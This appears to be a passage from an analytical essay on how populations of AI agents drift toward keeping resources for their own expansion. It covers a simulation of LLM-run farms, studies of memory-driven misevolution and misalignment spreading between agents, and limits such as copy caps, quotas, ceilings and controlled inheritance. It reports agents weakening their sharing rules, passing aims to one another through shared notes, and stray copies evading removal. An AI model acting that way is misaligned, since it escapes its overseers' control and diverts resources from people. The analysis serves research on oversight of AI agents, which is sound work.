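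*Interactive Alignment*, by the economist Sylvain Chassang (2026), is the closest thing to an experiment on this. Chassang simulated 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making all the farms' decisions. The farms differed only in their seeds and in a short list of written rules, which was also their only memory. Each set of starting rules had ten runs of 100 rounds.

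In each round a farm chose between two kinds of seed, whose yields it had to learn. Chassang's program then paired each barley farm with a hops farm. The two farms made beer only if both managers agreed to trade after considering each other's rules. Each farm decided how much of its beer to give to people and how much to invest in expansion.

At the end of the round, 40 farms died and new ones replaced them. A farm's chance of winning a new farm was proportional to what it had invested, and each new farm inherited the winner's rules. The model also revised every farm's rules each round based on recent results, with a limit of ten rules per farm. Each farm also had a 25 per cent chance that the model would rewrite one of its ten possible rules from scratch.

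All farms in a run started with the same rules. The simplest version required them to return at least half of their beer to people and to avoid rotten seeds. A farm that gives away half its beer gains new farms at half the rate of a farm that gives nothing. If 1 per cent of farms gave nothing, all trades went through and nobody rewrote any rules, the farms that gave nothing would make up half the population after about 15 rounds.

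Chassang also tried three versions in which farms could refuse to trade. In the first, they turned down partners who did not commit to returning at least 40 per cent. In the second, they also turned down partners who were not equally selective about their own partners. In the third, farms gave at least 50 per cent if their partner was committed to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise, and they relaxed their demands on partners when the average share across all farms had fallen below 40 per cent. The table shows averages over the ten runs.

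| Starting rules | Share of beer reaching people | Total beer reaching people | Total beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing only | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Sharing and refusal | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Sharing and strict refusal | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Conditional sharing and refusal | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Strict refusal gave people a larger share than ordinary refusal but hardly any more beer, because the farms rejected so many trades that they produced much less. Conditional refusal gave people the largest share and the most beer. In rounds 80 to 100, people's share was about 6 per cent under the first three sets of rules. Their share under conditional refusal also declined, but it stayed higher than under the two other kinds of refusal throughout.

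The original rule let a farm keep at most half of its beer, but by the end farms were keeping about 94 per cent. The number of farms never changed and the farms did not store beer, so the growth was in the share of output that AI systems direct to their own expansion, not in a stockpile. Nothing in gpt-6-luna changed, so any audit of the model that was accurate before the first round would still have been accurate after the last. Chassang found that commitments to people weakened, became conditional, or gave way to notes about growth and seeds, but the rules did not usually become openly selfish.

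### Why refusing to trade helps only for a time

When farms refuse to trade with those that don't share, a selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms. Suppose a fraction u of the farms are selfish and the rest give away half their beer. A sharing farm finds a willing partner with probability 1 − u and invests half of what it makes, while a selfish farm finds one with probability u and invests everything. The selfish fraction therefore shrinks if u is less than (1 − u)/2, or equivalently if u is below a third, and grows if u is above a third.

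The threshold is lopsided. Selfish farms need a third of the population to take over, but sharing farms in a selfish population would need two thirds. Chassang works out the consequences for N farms, where changes of type are rare, equally likely in both directions, and one farm is replaced at a time. If s is the fraction that sharing farms give away, the long-run share of sharing farms is

$$\frac{(1-s)^{N-1}}{1+(1-s)^{N-1}}$$

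With s at one half and only ten farms, this is 1 in 513, and it shrinks as the population grows. As Chassang says, assuming equal rates in both directions is generous because there are many more ways to weaken a rule than to rediscover it.

Conditional refusal is meant to remove the lopsidedness. Farms that use it share and enforce when they are a large majority and otherwise behave like selfish farms, so selfish farms never have an advantage over them. With two types of farm and suitable thresholds, Chassang proves that a population subject to rare changes spends at least half its time with every farm following the conditional rules, and therefore sharing. The drawback is that people receive nothing during the bad periods, though in the simulation Chassang gave them a smaller share instead.

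All of this requires farms to know each other's rules. Chassang calls that a strong assumption, and points out that even if a company publishes the principles its AI should follow, outsiders may not be able to check that the AI applies them to each decision. The method also needs many separate producers who depend on each other, because nobody could refuse to trade with a single firm that grew both the barley and the hops.

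### Selection or the rewriting prompt

Chassang attributes the decline to selection against sharing. Selection must have played some part, since farms that kept more beer won more new farms. But the model was also constantly rewriting the rules, and Chassang did not run a version without selection.

A rough calculation suggests that rewriting could account for much of the decline. Each round, the model has a 2.5 per cent chance (one tenth of 25 per cent) of rewriting a given rule from scratch. Suppose that new farms went to winners picked at random, and that farms gave half their beer if they had the sharing rule and nothing if they didn't. Half of the farms would have lost the rule after about 27 rounds, and people would receive about 18 per cent of the beer over the whole run and about 5 per cent in the last twenty rounds. If selection also worked at full strength, people would receive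 only about 5 per cent over the whole run and almost none after the thirtieth round. The measured figures for farms with only the sharing rule were 13.9 per cent overall and about 6 per cent late on, which is closer to the calculation without selection.

The comparison is crude because many of the farms that had lost the original rule kept a weaker version, and gpt-6-luna may give some beer away without any rule. Either would raise the measured figures and make selection look weaker than it was.

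The trade refusals provide some evidence on the other side. Refusing a trade can only reduce the amount of beer, yet farms with ordinary refusal gave people 44 per cent more beer in total than farms without it. Refusal could have raised the total by holding back farms that shared less. The longer sets of rules could also have mentioned the duty to share more than once, so losing one rule mattered less.

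Chassang repeated the experiment with two other models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini, and conditional refusal came first each time. With Qwen3-8B, the four shares were 16.9, 25.2, 27.1 and 34.4 per cent. With GPT-5-mini, Chassang made only one run of each kind and tried two ways of choosing which rule to rewrite. These checks make the ranking more believable, but they all involved selection. A simple test without it would give the 40 new farms to random winners, much as Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random in their simulated markets.

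Whether rewriting or selection causes most of the decline matters for any company whose agents keep notes on what worked. If rewriting is the main cause, better instructions for rewriting would solve much of the problem. Chassang's prompt asked the model to keep existing rules and add new observations, especially about seeds, but the sharing rule had to compete for limited space. If selection is the main cause, careful rewriting only delays the decline, because a few farms that lose the rule will spread. The cause makes no difference to an auditor, since the change is in the text either way.

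### Drift through memory

Other experiments have studied single agents that learn from their own records. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes two ways such agents can drift from their trained behaviour. An agent that remembers its past actions and their results may find that breaking a rule has repeatedly worked better than following it, and then break it more often. In a group, agents can also copy a rule-breaking strategy that worked for another agent. This copying resembles Chassang's farms, except that agents imitate successful behaviour instead of inheriting it.

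*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested whether accumulating memory alone can make an agent less safe. In one set-up, several language models received a memory of earlier successes and failures. They behaved unsafely in some cases with the memory and in none without it. The agents sometimes relied on shortcuts associated with past successes, and a few particular incidents could be enough to cause this. The researchers wrote some of the memories by hand, so that part of the test shows what a bad memory can do but not how often agents produce one.

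*SEABench* (2026) focuses on cases with no attacker, in which an agent's own updates to its memory and instruction files lead to misbehaviour under ordinary pressure and feedback from users. These are the relevant cases for a company that deploys well-meant agents and lets them learn.

Memory can also drift when nothing rewards the change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated summarising can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one, until the agent acts against what the user wanted. A purchasing agent might note that its manager likes to have a little spare computing capacity, and after a few summaries the note could become an instruction to always reserve some. If managers copy the agent because it never runs short, its successors will inherit that instruction.

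A trait can also spread beyond the agent that first had it. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that later agents sometimes acted on a goal that an earlier agent had left in memory, even when they did not share the goal and ran on a different model. Something similar happened outside a planned experiment during the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents passed aims to one another through a shared message board. Chassang points out that the reports do not suggest any agent made a full copy of itself. The aims spread instead through the notes on the board, which later agents read and built on.

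These studies and the incident show that memory and shared text can carry a trait from one agent to another while the weights stay the same, a possibility that a model audit would need to rule out. They concern unsafe behaviour, however, and none of them measured whether agents gained resources.

### Auditing the whole deployment, repeatedly

Auditors could instead examine the deployed system, including its prompt, memory, tools and accounts, and do so again whenever it changes. *ANCHOR* (2026), for example, tests autonomous agents instead of models alone, but its auditor plays a malicious user seeking help with serious harm, so the audit would not examine an agent's budget.

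The saboteur experiment gives another reason for audits to include an agent's surroundings. The models Treutlein and colleagues trained misbehaved mainly on work for Anthropic, and would have been hard to tell from the harmless versions without such tasks. Likewise, a habit of renewing subscriptions shows up only in an agent that has subscriptions to renew.

Auditing every set-up may be practical. Suppose a company runs one model with every combination of 20 prompts, 5 sets of tools and 4 budgets, or 400 set-ups. The researcher in the saboteur experiment spent at most two hours on five models, or 24 minutes each. At that rate, 400 set-ups would take him 160 hours. Text is also easier to check than weights. Chassang's 100 farms each had at most ten rules of 50 words, or 50,000 words in total, and a language model could compare them with the original every round. An auditor able to restore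 missing rules could have prevented most of the drift.

The audits would have to be frequent. If someone checked the farms only every tenth round, 94 per cent of them would have had at least one rule rewritten from scratch since the previous check. An audit that removed acquisitive variants would act as a screen, and it would have to catch more than half of the large-allowance assistants each quarter to stop them from spreading. The best tool in *AuditBench* would barely reach that rate on hidden behaviours, but an allowance is visible in the settings.

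Auditors can easily detect allowances, but they have difficulty deciding what counts as a fault. An assistant with $50,000 a month is doing what its operator set it up to do. Treutlein's colleague caught the saboteurs by reading the worst individual conversations, but an auditor who read the worst of the 4,000 assistants' records would find only an assistant with a large budget and good results.

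The auditor would have to add up the budgets and compare the total with the previous quarter's to notice that the fleet was directing more money. The auditor would also need a standard for judging the total. Chassang's simulation had one, because the first rule required farms to return at least half of their beer. The invented company never wrote down how much its assistants should direct in total, so an auditor could report that the sum had risen from $29 million a month to $188 million, but the managers would have to decide whether that was a problem.

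## Copy caps, resource quotas and controlled inheritance

The managers could have judged the rise to $188 million against a limit if they had set one beforehand. Cadotte (2026) points out in *Evolutionary AI Control* that every agent can pass its own safety checks while the population breaks a collective limit.

A company, a cloud provider or a government could limit the number of systems, the amount each may hold, or the total they all hold. The table applies each limit to the 1,000 agents from the earlier example, of which 990 hold 10 units and 10 hold 12. It gives the population's total holdings after 100 rounds if only one route to growth is open. Under growth in numbers, people deploy 10 per cent more agents every round. Under change in the mix, the 12-unit agents have a 10 per cent reproductive advantage in a population of constant size. Under handing-on, each successor inherits its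 predecessor's units and adds one.

| Limit | Growth in numbers | Change in the mix | Handing-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 138 million | 11,986 | 110,020 |
| 1,000 agents | 10,020 | 11,986 | 110,020 |
| 15 units per agent | about 138 million | 11,986 | 15,000 |
| 15,000 units in total | 15,000 | 11,986 | 15,000 |

The change in the mix comes out the same in every row because agents with 12 units comply with all the limits.

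### A cap on copies

A copy cap limits how many copies of a model can run at once. A provider that hosts the model can enforce the cap because every copy runs on its servers and it can refuse to start another. Nobody can do this once a developer has published the model's weights.

A copy cap would also need a definition of a copy. A limit on how many models can run at once would affect the compound systems Drexler describes very differently from a limit on how many models those systems can start per day.

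A bigger problem is that a cap on copies doesn't limit the resources each copy holds. Suppose customers want 10 per cent more work from the agents every round, and the work takes resources in proportion. Without a cap, operators add agents that hold about 10 units each. With a cap of 1,000 agents, they give each agent more instead, so the average holding passes 15 units in the fifth round and reaches 1,176 by the fiftieth. The total by then is about 1.18 million units either way. That is the extreme case, since one agent with 1,176 units may be a poor substitute for 117 agents with 10 each. But the cap also makes places scarce, which gives operators a stronger reason to keep the agents that do the most with theirs.

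Fishing authorities ran into the same problem when they limited the number of boats. Rebecca Reid told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when the fisheries department restricted licences, boat numbers or boat lengths, people responded with faster, stronger vessels and better nets (proceedings on openparliament.ca). The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* calls this "capital stuffing" and warns that it can cancel the benefit of removing boats. According to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, charging for licences slows the growth of fishing capacity but doesn't stop it in the long run.

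These accounts are about boats, and Conservation Evidence's *Limit the number of fishing permits/licences to limit vessel or fisher numbers* reports no studies that measured how licence limits affect fish populations.

### A quota for each system

A per-system quota limits how much each agent can hold. Whoever supplies the resource can enforce it. For example, a bank can limit an account, and a cloud company can limit how much computing an agent rents. If the quota covers inherited holdings, inheritance can't raise an agent's holdings above 15 units. The quota also keeps out new variants that would hold 20 or 50.

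An operator can get around a per-agent quota by splitting one agent into several. Suppose a job needs 150 units, and every agent needs one more unit just to run. A single agent would hold 151 units. Under a quota of 15, each agent has only 14 for the job, so the operator deploys 11 agents, which together hold 161 units, 10 more than without the quota. The quota also gives an advantage to variants that readily start helpers. This resembles the Sybil attack in computer science, in which one party poses as many to get more than its share.

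A register of agents would make splitting easier to detect. Each agent would have an identifier tied to a person or company, and banks and cloud providers would refuse to serve agents without one. The quota could then apply to everything one owner runs. Owners could respond by setting up more companies, so the register would also have to record who controls each company.

Some resources would still go uncounted. An agent with 15 units of its own might place orders with a contractor that has 1,000, and the agent's account would show only the 15.

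A copy cap and a per-agent quota work better together, because agents usually get around a quota by making more copies and around a copy cap by holding more units each. With at most 1,000 agents and at most 15 units each, the total cannot pass 15,000, which is 50 per cent above the starting total. This limit holds only if the same authority can count both agents and units.

### A ceiling on the total

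A ceiling limits the total units that AI systems hold, whoever runs them. It stops all three kinds of growth at the same point, but it doesn't stop selection. If the ceiling is 10,020 units, the 12-unit agents can still displace the others, leaving 835 agents instead of 1,000. One operator could also end up with nearly all of the permitted units.

Somebody has to divide the total allowed under a cap among operators. Giving out permits in proportion to existing holdings might be easiest to agree on, because nobody has to give anything up at the start. But it rewards the operators whose agents have gathered the most, and it gives anyone who expects a cap a reason to expand before it takes effect.

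A regulator could sell the permits instead. Suppose it sells 40 permits to the operators of the ten agents in the shared pool, where each agent's units earned from $10 for the first down to $1 for the tenth. The price settles between $6 and $7, and each operator buys four permits because a fifth unit would earn only $6. With twenty agents, the price rises to between $8 and $9 and each operator buys two. The price adjusts when the number of agents changes, so nobody has to recalculate a penalty weight.

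Selling permits also changes which agents selection favours, because permits cost the operator money and impact penalties don't. At $8.50 a permit, an agent that takes seven units earns $49 and needs $59.50 in permits, while an agent that takes two earns $19 and needs $17. Managers who keep the most profitable agents would then keep the one that takes less.

The example uses a single unit for all resources, but real resources come in different units. Computing power can be measured in chip-hours and money in dollars, but there is no obvious way to convert either into customer data or permission to sign contracts. A cap on computing power alone would leave agents free to accumulate the other resources.

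Fisheries offer some evidence about caps with tradable shares. Under individual transferable quotas, each boat or firm owns a fixed share of the total allowed catch and can sell that share. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, examined catch records from 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had such quotas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharing the catch helps save the fish*. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen to 10 per cent of its historic high. By 2003, collapse was half as common among fisheries with individual quotas as among the others, according to UC Santa Barbara, Costello's university.

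The 121 fisheries are about 1 per cent of the sample. Governments chose which fisheries to convert, so some of the difference may come from that choice. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the ceiling from the effect of owning a share in it.

Ownership probably matters less for AI than for fisheries. Someone who owns a share of a fishery gains when the fish recover, which is a reason to look after them. A permit to run AI agents would not become more productive if other operators held back. Its owner would still want unlicensed agents found, because they compete with licensed ones and make permits less valuable.

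The FAO also describes a type of limit between a copy cap and a catch quota. Authorities give each vessel capacity units based on features such as length and engine power, and cap the total number of units. Anyone who wants a larger boat has to buy units from someone else. Under an equivalent rule for agents, one agent could grow from 10 units to 12 only if others gave up two.

### Why removing stray copies is not enough

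All these limits apply only to agents that someone has counted. A customer might keep a copy after a contract ends, or an agent might start one on a computer that its operator does not control. Reliably removing these uncounted copies would be enough if no new ones appeared.

Suppose the 1,000 permitted agents grow in number by 10 per cent a round, and that new strays equal to 1 per cent of the permitted agents appear each round. Monitoring removes strays fast enough that each leaves only half a successor on average. With H for permitted agents and S for strays:

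$$H_{t+1} = 1.1\,H_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = 0.5\,S_t + 0.01\,H_t$$

The first round brings 10 strays. In the second round those 10 leave 5 successors and 11 new strays appear, which makes 16. After 50 rounds, the population has 117,391 permitted agents and

$$S_{50} = 0.01 \times 1000 \times \frac{1.1^{50} - 0.5^{50}}{1.1 - 0.5} \approx 1{,}957$$

Any stray an inspector traced would belong to a line that was dying out. But if each stray holds 10 units, the strays together hold almost twice as much as the whole population did at the start.

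The arithmetic comes from an ecological model that Ronald Pulliam published in 1988. Some animals live in good habitat (a source), where births exceed deaths, and others in poor habitat (a sink), where deaths exceed births. Animals that find no room in the source move to the sink. *Source-Sink Dynamics* (2020), a teaching exercise built on the model, has a source with room for 25 animals and a surplus of 10 a year. Without new arrivals, the sink population would shrink by 10 per cent a year. With 10 arrivals a year, it levels off at 100 animals, four times the source population.

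Field biologists have found real populations whose dependence on migration was hidden. The Greenland white-fronted geese that winter at Wexford in Ireland looked like a source population. But *Integrated population modelling reveals a perceived source to be a cryptic sink* estimates that without migration the flock would have shrunk by 10 per cent a year between 1983 and 2010, leaving about 6 per cent of it. With migration in both directions, the estimated change was only about 1 per cent a year, so counting the geese could not reveal that the flock depended on arrivals.

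The source matters more than the removal rate in the stray-copy example too.

| Change | Strays after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 1,957 |
| Remove every stray before it leaves a successor | 1,067 |
| Halve the rate at which new strays appear | 978 |
| Hold the permitted agents at 1,000 | 20 |
| Hold the permitted agents at 1,000 and remove every stray before it leaves a successor | 10 |

Even the best possible clean-up removes less than half of the strays, because the growing permitted population keeps producing more. A copy cap on the permitted agents reduces strays far more, which is a reason to want one even though each agent can still grow.

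In the growing population, strays settle at about 1.7 per cent of the permitted agents, so their share does not show the growing risk from new strays, any of which might be able to evade removal. Over 50 rounds, the growing population produces 11,639 new strays, not counting the strays' own successors. If one in 10,000 can evade removal, the chance that at least one such stray appears is 69 per cent. With the permitted agents held at 1,000, only 500 new strays appear and the chance is 5 per cent. An evader that leaves more than one successor on average can spread even if no new strays appear, and a cap on the permitted agents then no longer helps.

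### Controlling what successors inherit

Selection needs successors to resemble their predecessors, and rules about inheritance can limit that resemblance. Suppose that every new agent starts from a fixed template with 10 units, whatever its predecessor held. The 12-unit agents may still get 10 per cent more successors, but those successors hold 10. In the first round of the example with no limit on numbers, growth in numbers added 10.02 units and the change in the mix added 1.98. With the template, the 11 successors of the 12-unit agents each hold 2 units less than their predecessors, so handing-on contributes minus 22. The total falls by 10 units to 10,010, which is 1,001 agents with 10 units each.

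But the people who write the template may revise it. If the invented company replaced its assistants' separate settings with one template, then copied its best assistant's settings into that template, all 4,000 assistants would have the $50,000 allowance after one review. The fleet would immediately direct $200 million a month, more than it reached after two years of copying assistants individually. Requiring someone to approve every successor has the same weakness, since the company's managers approved every copy. Controlled inheritance helps only if whoever changes the template ignores the results that larger budgets bring, or treats the budget as fixed.

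Another rule could require each agent to return its holdings when it shuts down. The chain of 100 systems that each gained one unit would then never hold more than one unit. If each of the 1,000 agents gained one unit a round and returned it, the total would never exceed 11,020, compared with 110,020 after 100 rounds if agents passed their gains on to their successors.

However, the returned units have to go to somebody. If they go back to operators who use them to deploy more agents, the population grows. In the first round, the 1,000 agents return 1,000 units, which is enough to deploy 100 new agents with 10 units each. The number of agents also grows by 10 per cent in every later round. To prevent this, an operator would also need a copy cap, or would have to use the returned units for something other than AI.

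Returning holdings at shutdown also does nothing while an agent keeps running. An agent that gains one unit a round and never shuts down has 100 extra units after 100 rounds, even without a successor. A maximum term of ten rounds would limit its gain to 10 units.

Operators could also wipe each agent's memory before its replacement starts. That would remove the note about reserving spare computing capacity, along with everything useful the agent had learned. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on software tasks came from inherited changes to code, which a strict reset would have erased. To keep some of that learning, operators could let reviewers copy particular lessons into the template. Reviewers would have to spot which lessons raise resource use, and one that also raises revenue may look like an ordinary improvement.

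Animals evolved a version of controlled inheritance. In many species a small group of cells, the germ line, separates from the rest of the body early in development, and only its descendants become eggs or sperm. A mutation that makes a skin cell divide faster can spread in the skin, but the animal's offspring will not inherit it. *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987), by the biologist Leo Buss, treats the cells of a body as a population in which selection can favour variants that harm the animal, and argues that arrangements like the germ line limit conflict between cell lineages.

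Cancer occurs when a cell lineage multiplies despite the body's controls. According to the World Health Organization's cancer agency, about one person in five develops cancer in their lifetime. The germ line therefore does not prevent harmful growth within a lifetime, but it does mean that a tumour usually dies with its host and the next generation starts again from cells that took no part in the competition. A few cancers can spread from one host to another. Facial tumours in Tasmanian devils spread through bites, and the tumour cells now living in many devils descend from a single animal that died long ago.

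AI systems are in some ways closer to Tasmanian devils, whose cancers can spread from one animal to another. A tumour cell needs an unusual route to another body, while a prompt or memory file can pass between computers by ordinary copying. An inheritance rule would therefore have to cover everything one agent can pass to another, including accounts, and growth within each agent's term would still need a limit.

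Requiring agents to reproduce only from a company's template could also move selection to a higher level. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes how, in the evolution of cells and organisms, changes that prevent the parts from replicating independently suppress differences in reproductive success among them. Natural selection may then act on the larger wholes. Under the template rule, selection would act on differences between companies. A firm with a generous template might win customers from a stricter firm and expand, even though no agent in either firm could pass anything on.

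### Proposals and current rules

The most detailed proposal for a central limit concerns physical robots. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider machines that could build offspring with 3D printers and automated assembly. They warn of "multiplication risk", in which individually harmless robots become so numerous that they use up an area's space, energy or materials, as a swarm of locusts does. Their main remedy is to allow reproduction only in one or a few centres. Staff there could count the robots, limit how many the centre makes per day, test new ones before release, and use a switch to stop reproduction altogether.

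A reproduction centre combines a copy cap with controlled inheritance. Staff could inspect each robot's specification before building its body, and destroy the specification if it failed a test. Eiben and colleagues also want staff to check that each new robot still has the values its designers intended. To work as a screen, the tests would have to remove more than the break-even share of acquisitive variants. The daily limit on new robots would still hold if the tests missed those variants.

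Eiben and colleagues expect evolving robots to find ways around the centre, and they discuss three. Robots might reproduce elsewhere. The researchers consider this very unlikely, and people could prevent it by controlling the supply of an ingredient the robots need. Robots might also stop sharing their operating data, so each should have to carry a recorder like an aircraft's. Finally, people might become fond of robots with appealing features and hesitate to switch them off. Users similarly campaigned to keep GPT-4o.

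Anyone who has a software agent's files can copy it without a printer. The equivalent of the essential ingredient is computing power. Large models run on specialised processors, which manufacturers can count and data centres can meter more easily than anyone can count copies. A limit on the computing power AI agents may use would cap one resource and also restrain the number of agents, since each one needs some. Better software could partly undo the limit by getting more work out of each processor, just as better nets increased the catch of a limited number of boats.

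Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call for stricter human control than Eiben's group does. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". In their paper, they also propose treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures to disfavour deception.

The hypothetical company already meets the requirement for human control within its own fleet, but its budgets still rose. A central authority that judged agents by revenue could raise budgets across a whole economy. It could also cap them, but centralising control doesn't guarantee that it would.

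Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole agentic system, which a regulator could check. Assessors would ask whether agents can create instances on their own, whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist in successors, whether these parts vary, whether any pressures select among them, and whether agents have access to resources such as browsers, cloud services and robots. The invented fleet has all of these properties except autonomous copying, because people do the copying.

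Rana and Singh would then attach conditions to release. Developers would have to sign agent variants, keep them revocable, run them in isolated environments, have risky tool calls logged independently, and pass shutdown tests fixed in advance. Agents could not deploy themselves unsupervised or acquire cloud resources autonomously. None of these conditions caps the size of the population, and the company's fleet could meet most of them while its spending rose to $188 million a month. The ban on acquiring cloud resources might stop the assistants from buying computing time with their allowances, but they could still buy other services.

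The lineage records that Rana and Singh want from developers would supply much of the data needed for the Price equation. The records would cover prompts, memory, tool libraries, adapters, merged models, reward models and deployment settings, but not accounts or contracts, so they would not show everything that is inherited.

Rana and Singh wrote in July 2026 that many existing governance frameworks focus mainly on intended use, model capability, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. They cite the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They consider such measures necessary but argue that these do not identify when a system becomes a population of persistent agents that can change and undergo selection.

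The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model. The threshold applies to the training of one model, and a developer that crosses it may still train the model and run as many copies as it likes.

### What the limits would cost

A body that approved every copy of every AI system would decide which companies could have AI workers and how many. It could favour its allies or delay their rivals. An intruder who took control of the approval system could authorise copies or stop everyone's agents at once. Having several approving bodies would divide that power, but operators would go to the most lenient one. AI variants that tend to accumulate resources could then spread from there.

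Dividing a ceiling into quotas can also leave large holders in a strong position. NiCHE's *Troubling the License* (2020), on British Columbia's fisheries, describes owners with many licences and large amounts of quota, which they can fish themselves or lease to others. Many smaller harvesters hold only one or two licences and have to decide whether to buy or lease more from the larger businesses. One active harvester told a parliamentary inquiry that when quotas came in, some people lost out and left the industry or could no longer afford to fish. Small firms might likewise end up renting the right to run agents from the companies that had the most agents when the ceiling took effect.

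Limits also prevent useful work. In the shared pool, ten agents that take everything earn their operators $550. With a ceiling of 40 units, they earn $340. The ceiling costs the operators $210 and leaves 60 units for people, so it is justified only if those units are worth more than $3.50 each, on average, to the people who get them. A regulator would rarely know this figure. Tradable permits at least direct the permitted units to the operators who can pay most, although an advertiser may be able to pay more than a hospital.

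A government that caps agents on its own also puts its country at a disadvantage. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 agents, growing by 10 per cent a round. If one country holds its agents at 1,000, the two together have 118,391 agents after 50 rounds instead of 234,782, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are in the country with the cap. If its operators move their work abroad, even the reduction in the total disappears. The country has then given up the output and any military or scientific advantage, and the agents' holdings still grow. Open-access fisheries have the same problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that new entrants can replace any capacity that a buyout removes.

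A country with a large market has some influence over operators elsewhere, because it could bar agents without permits from trading with its companies, as Chassang's farms refused partners that did not share. Under an international agreement adopted in 2009, ports similarly turn away foreign vessels when there is good evidence that they took part in illegal fishing. A permit rule for AI agents would reach only those that want to do business in the market, and someone would still have to tell an agent's purchases from a person's.
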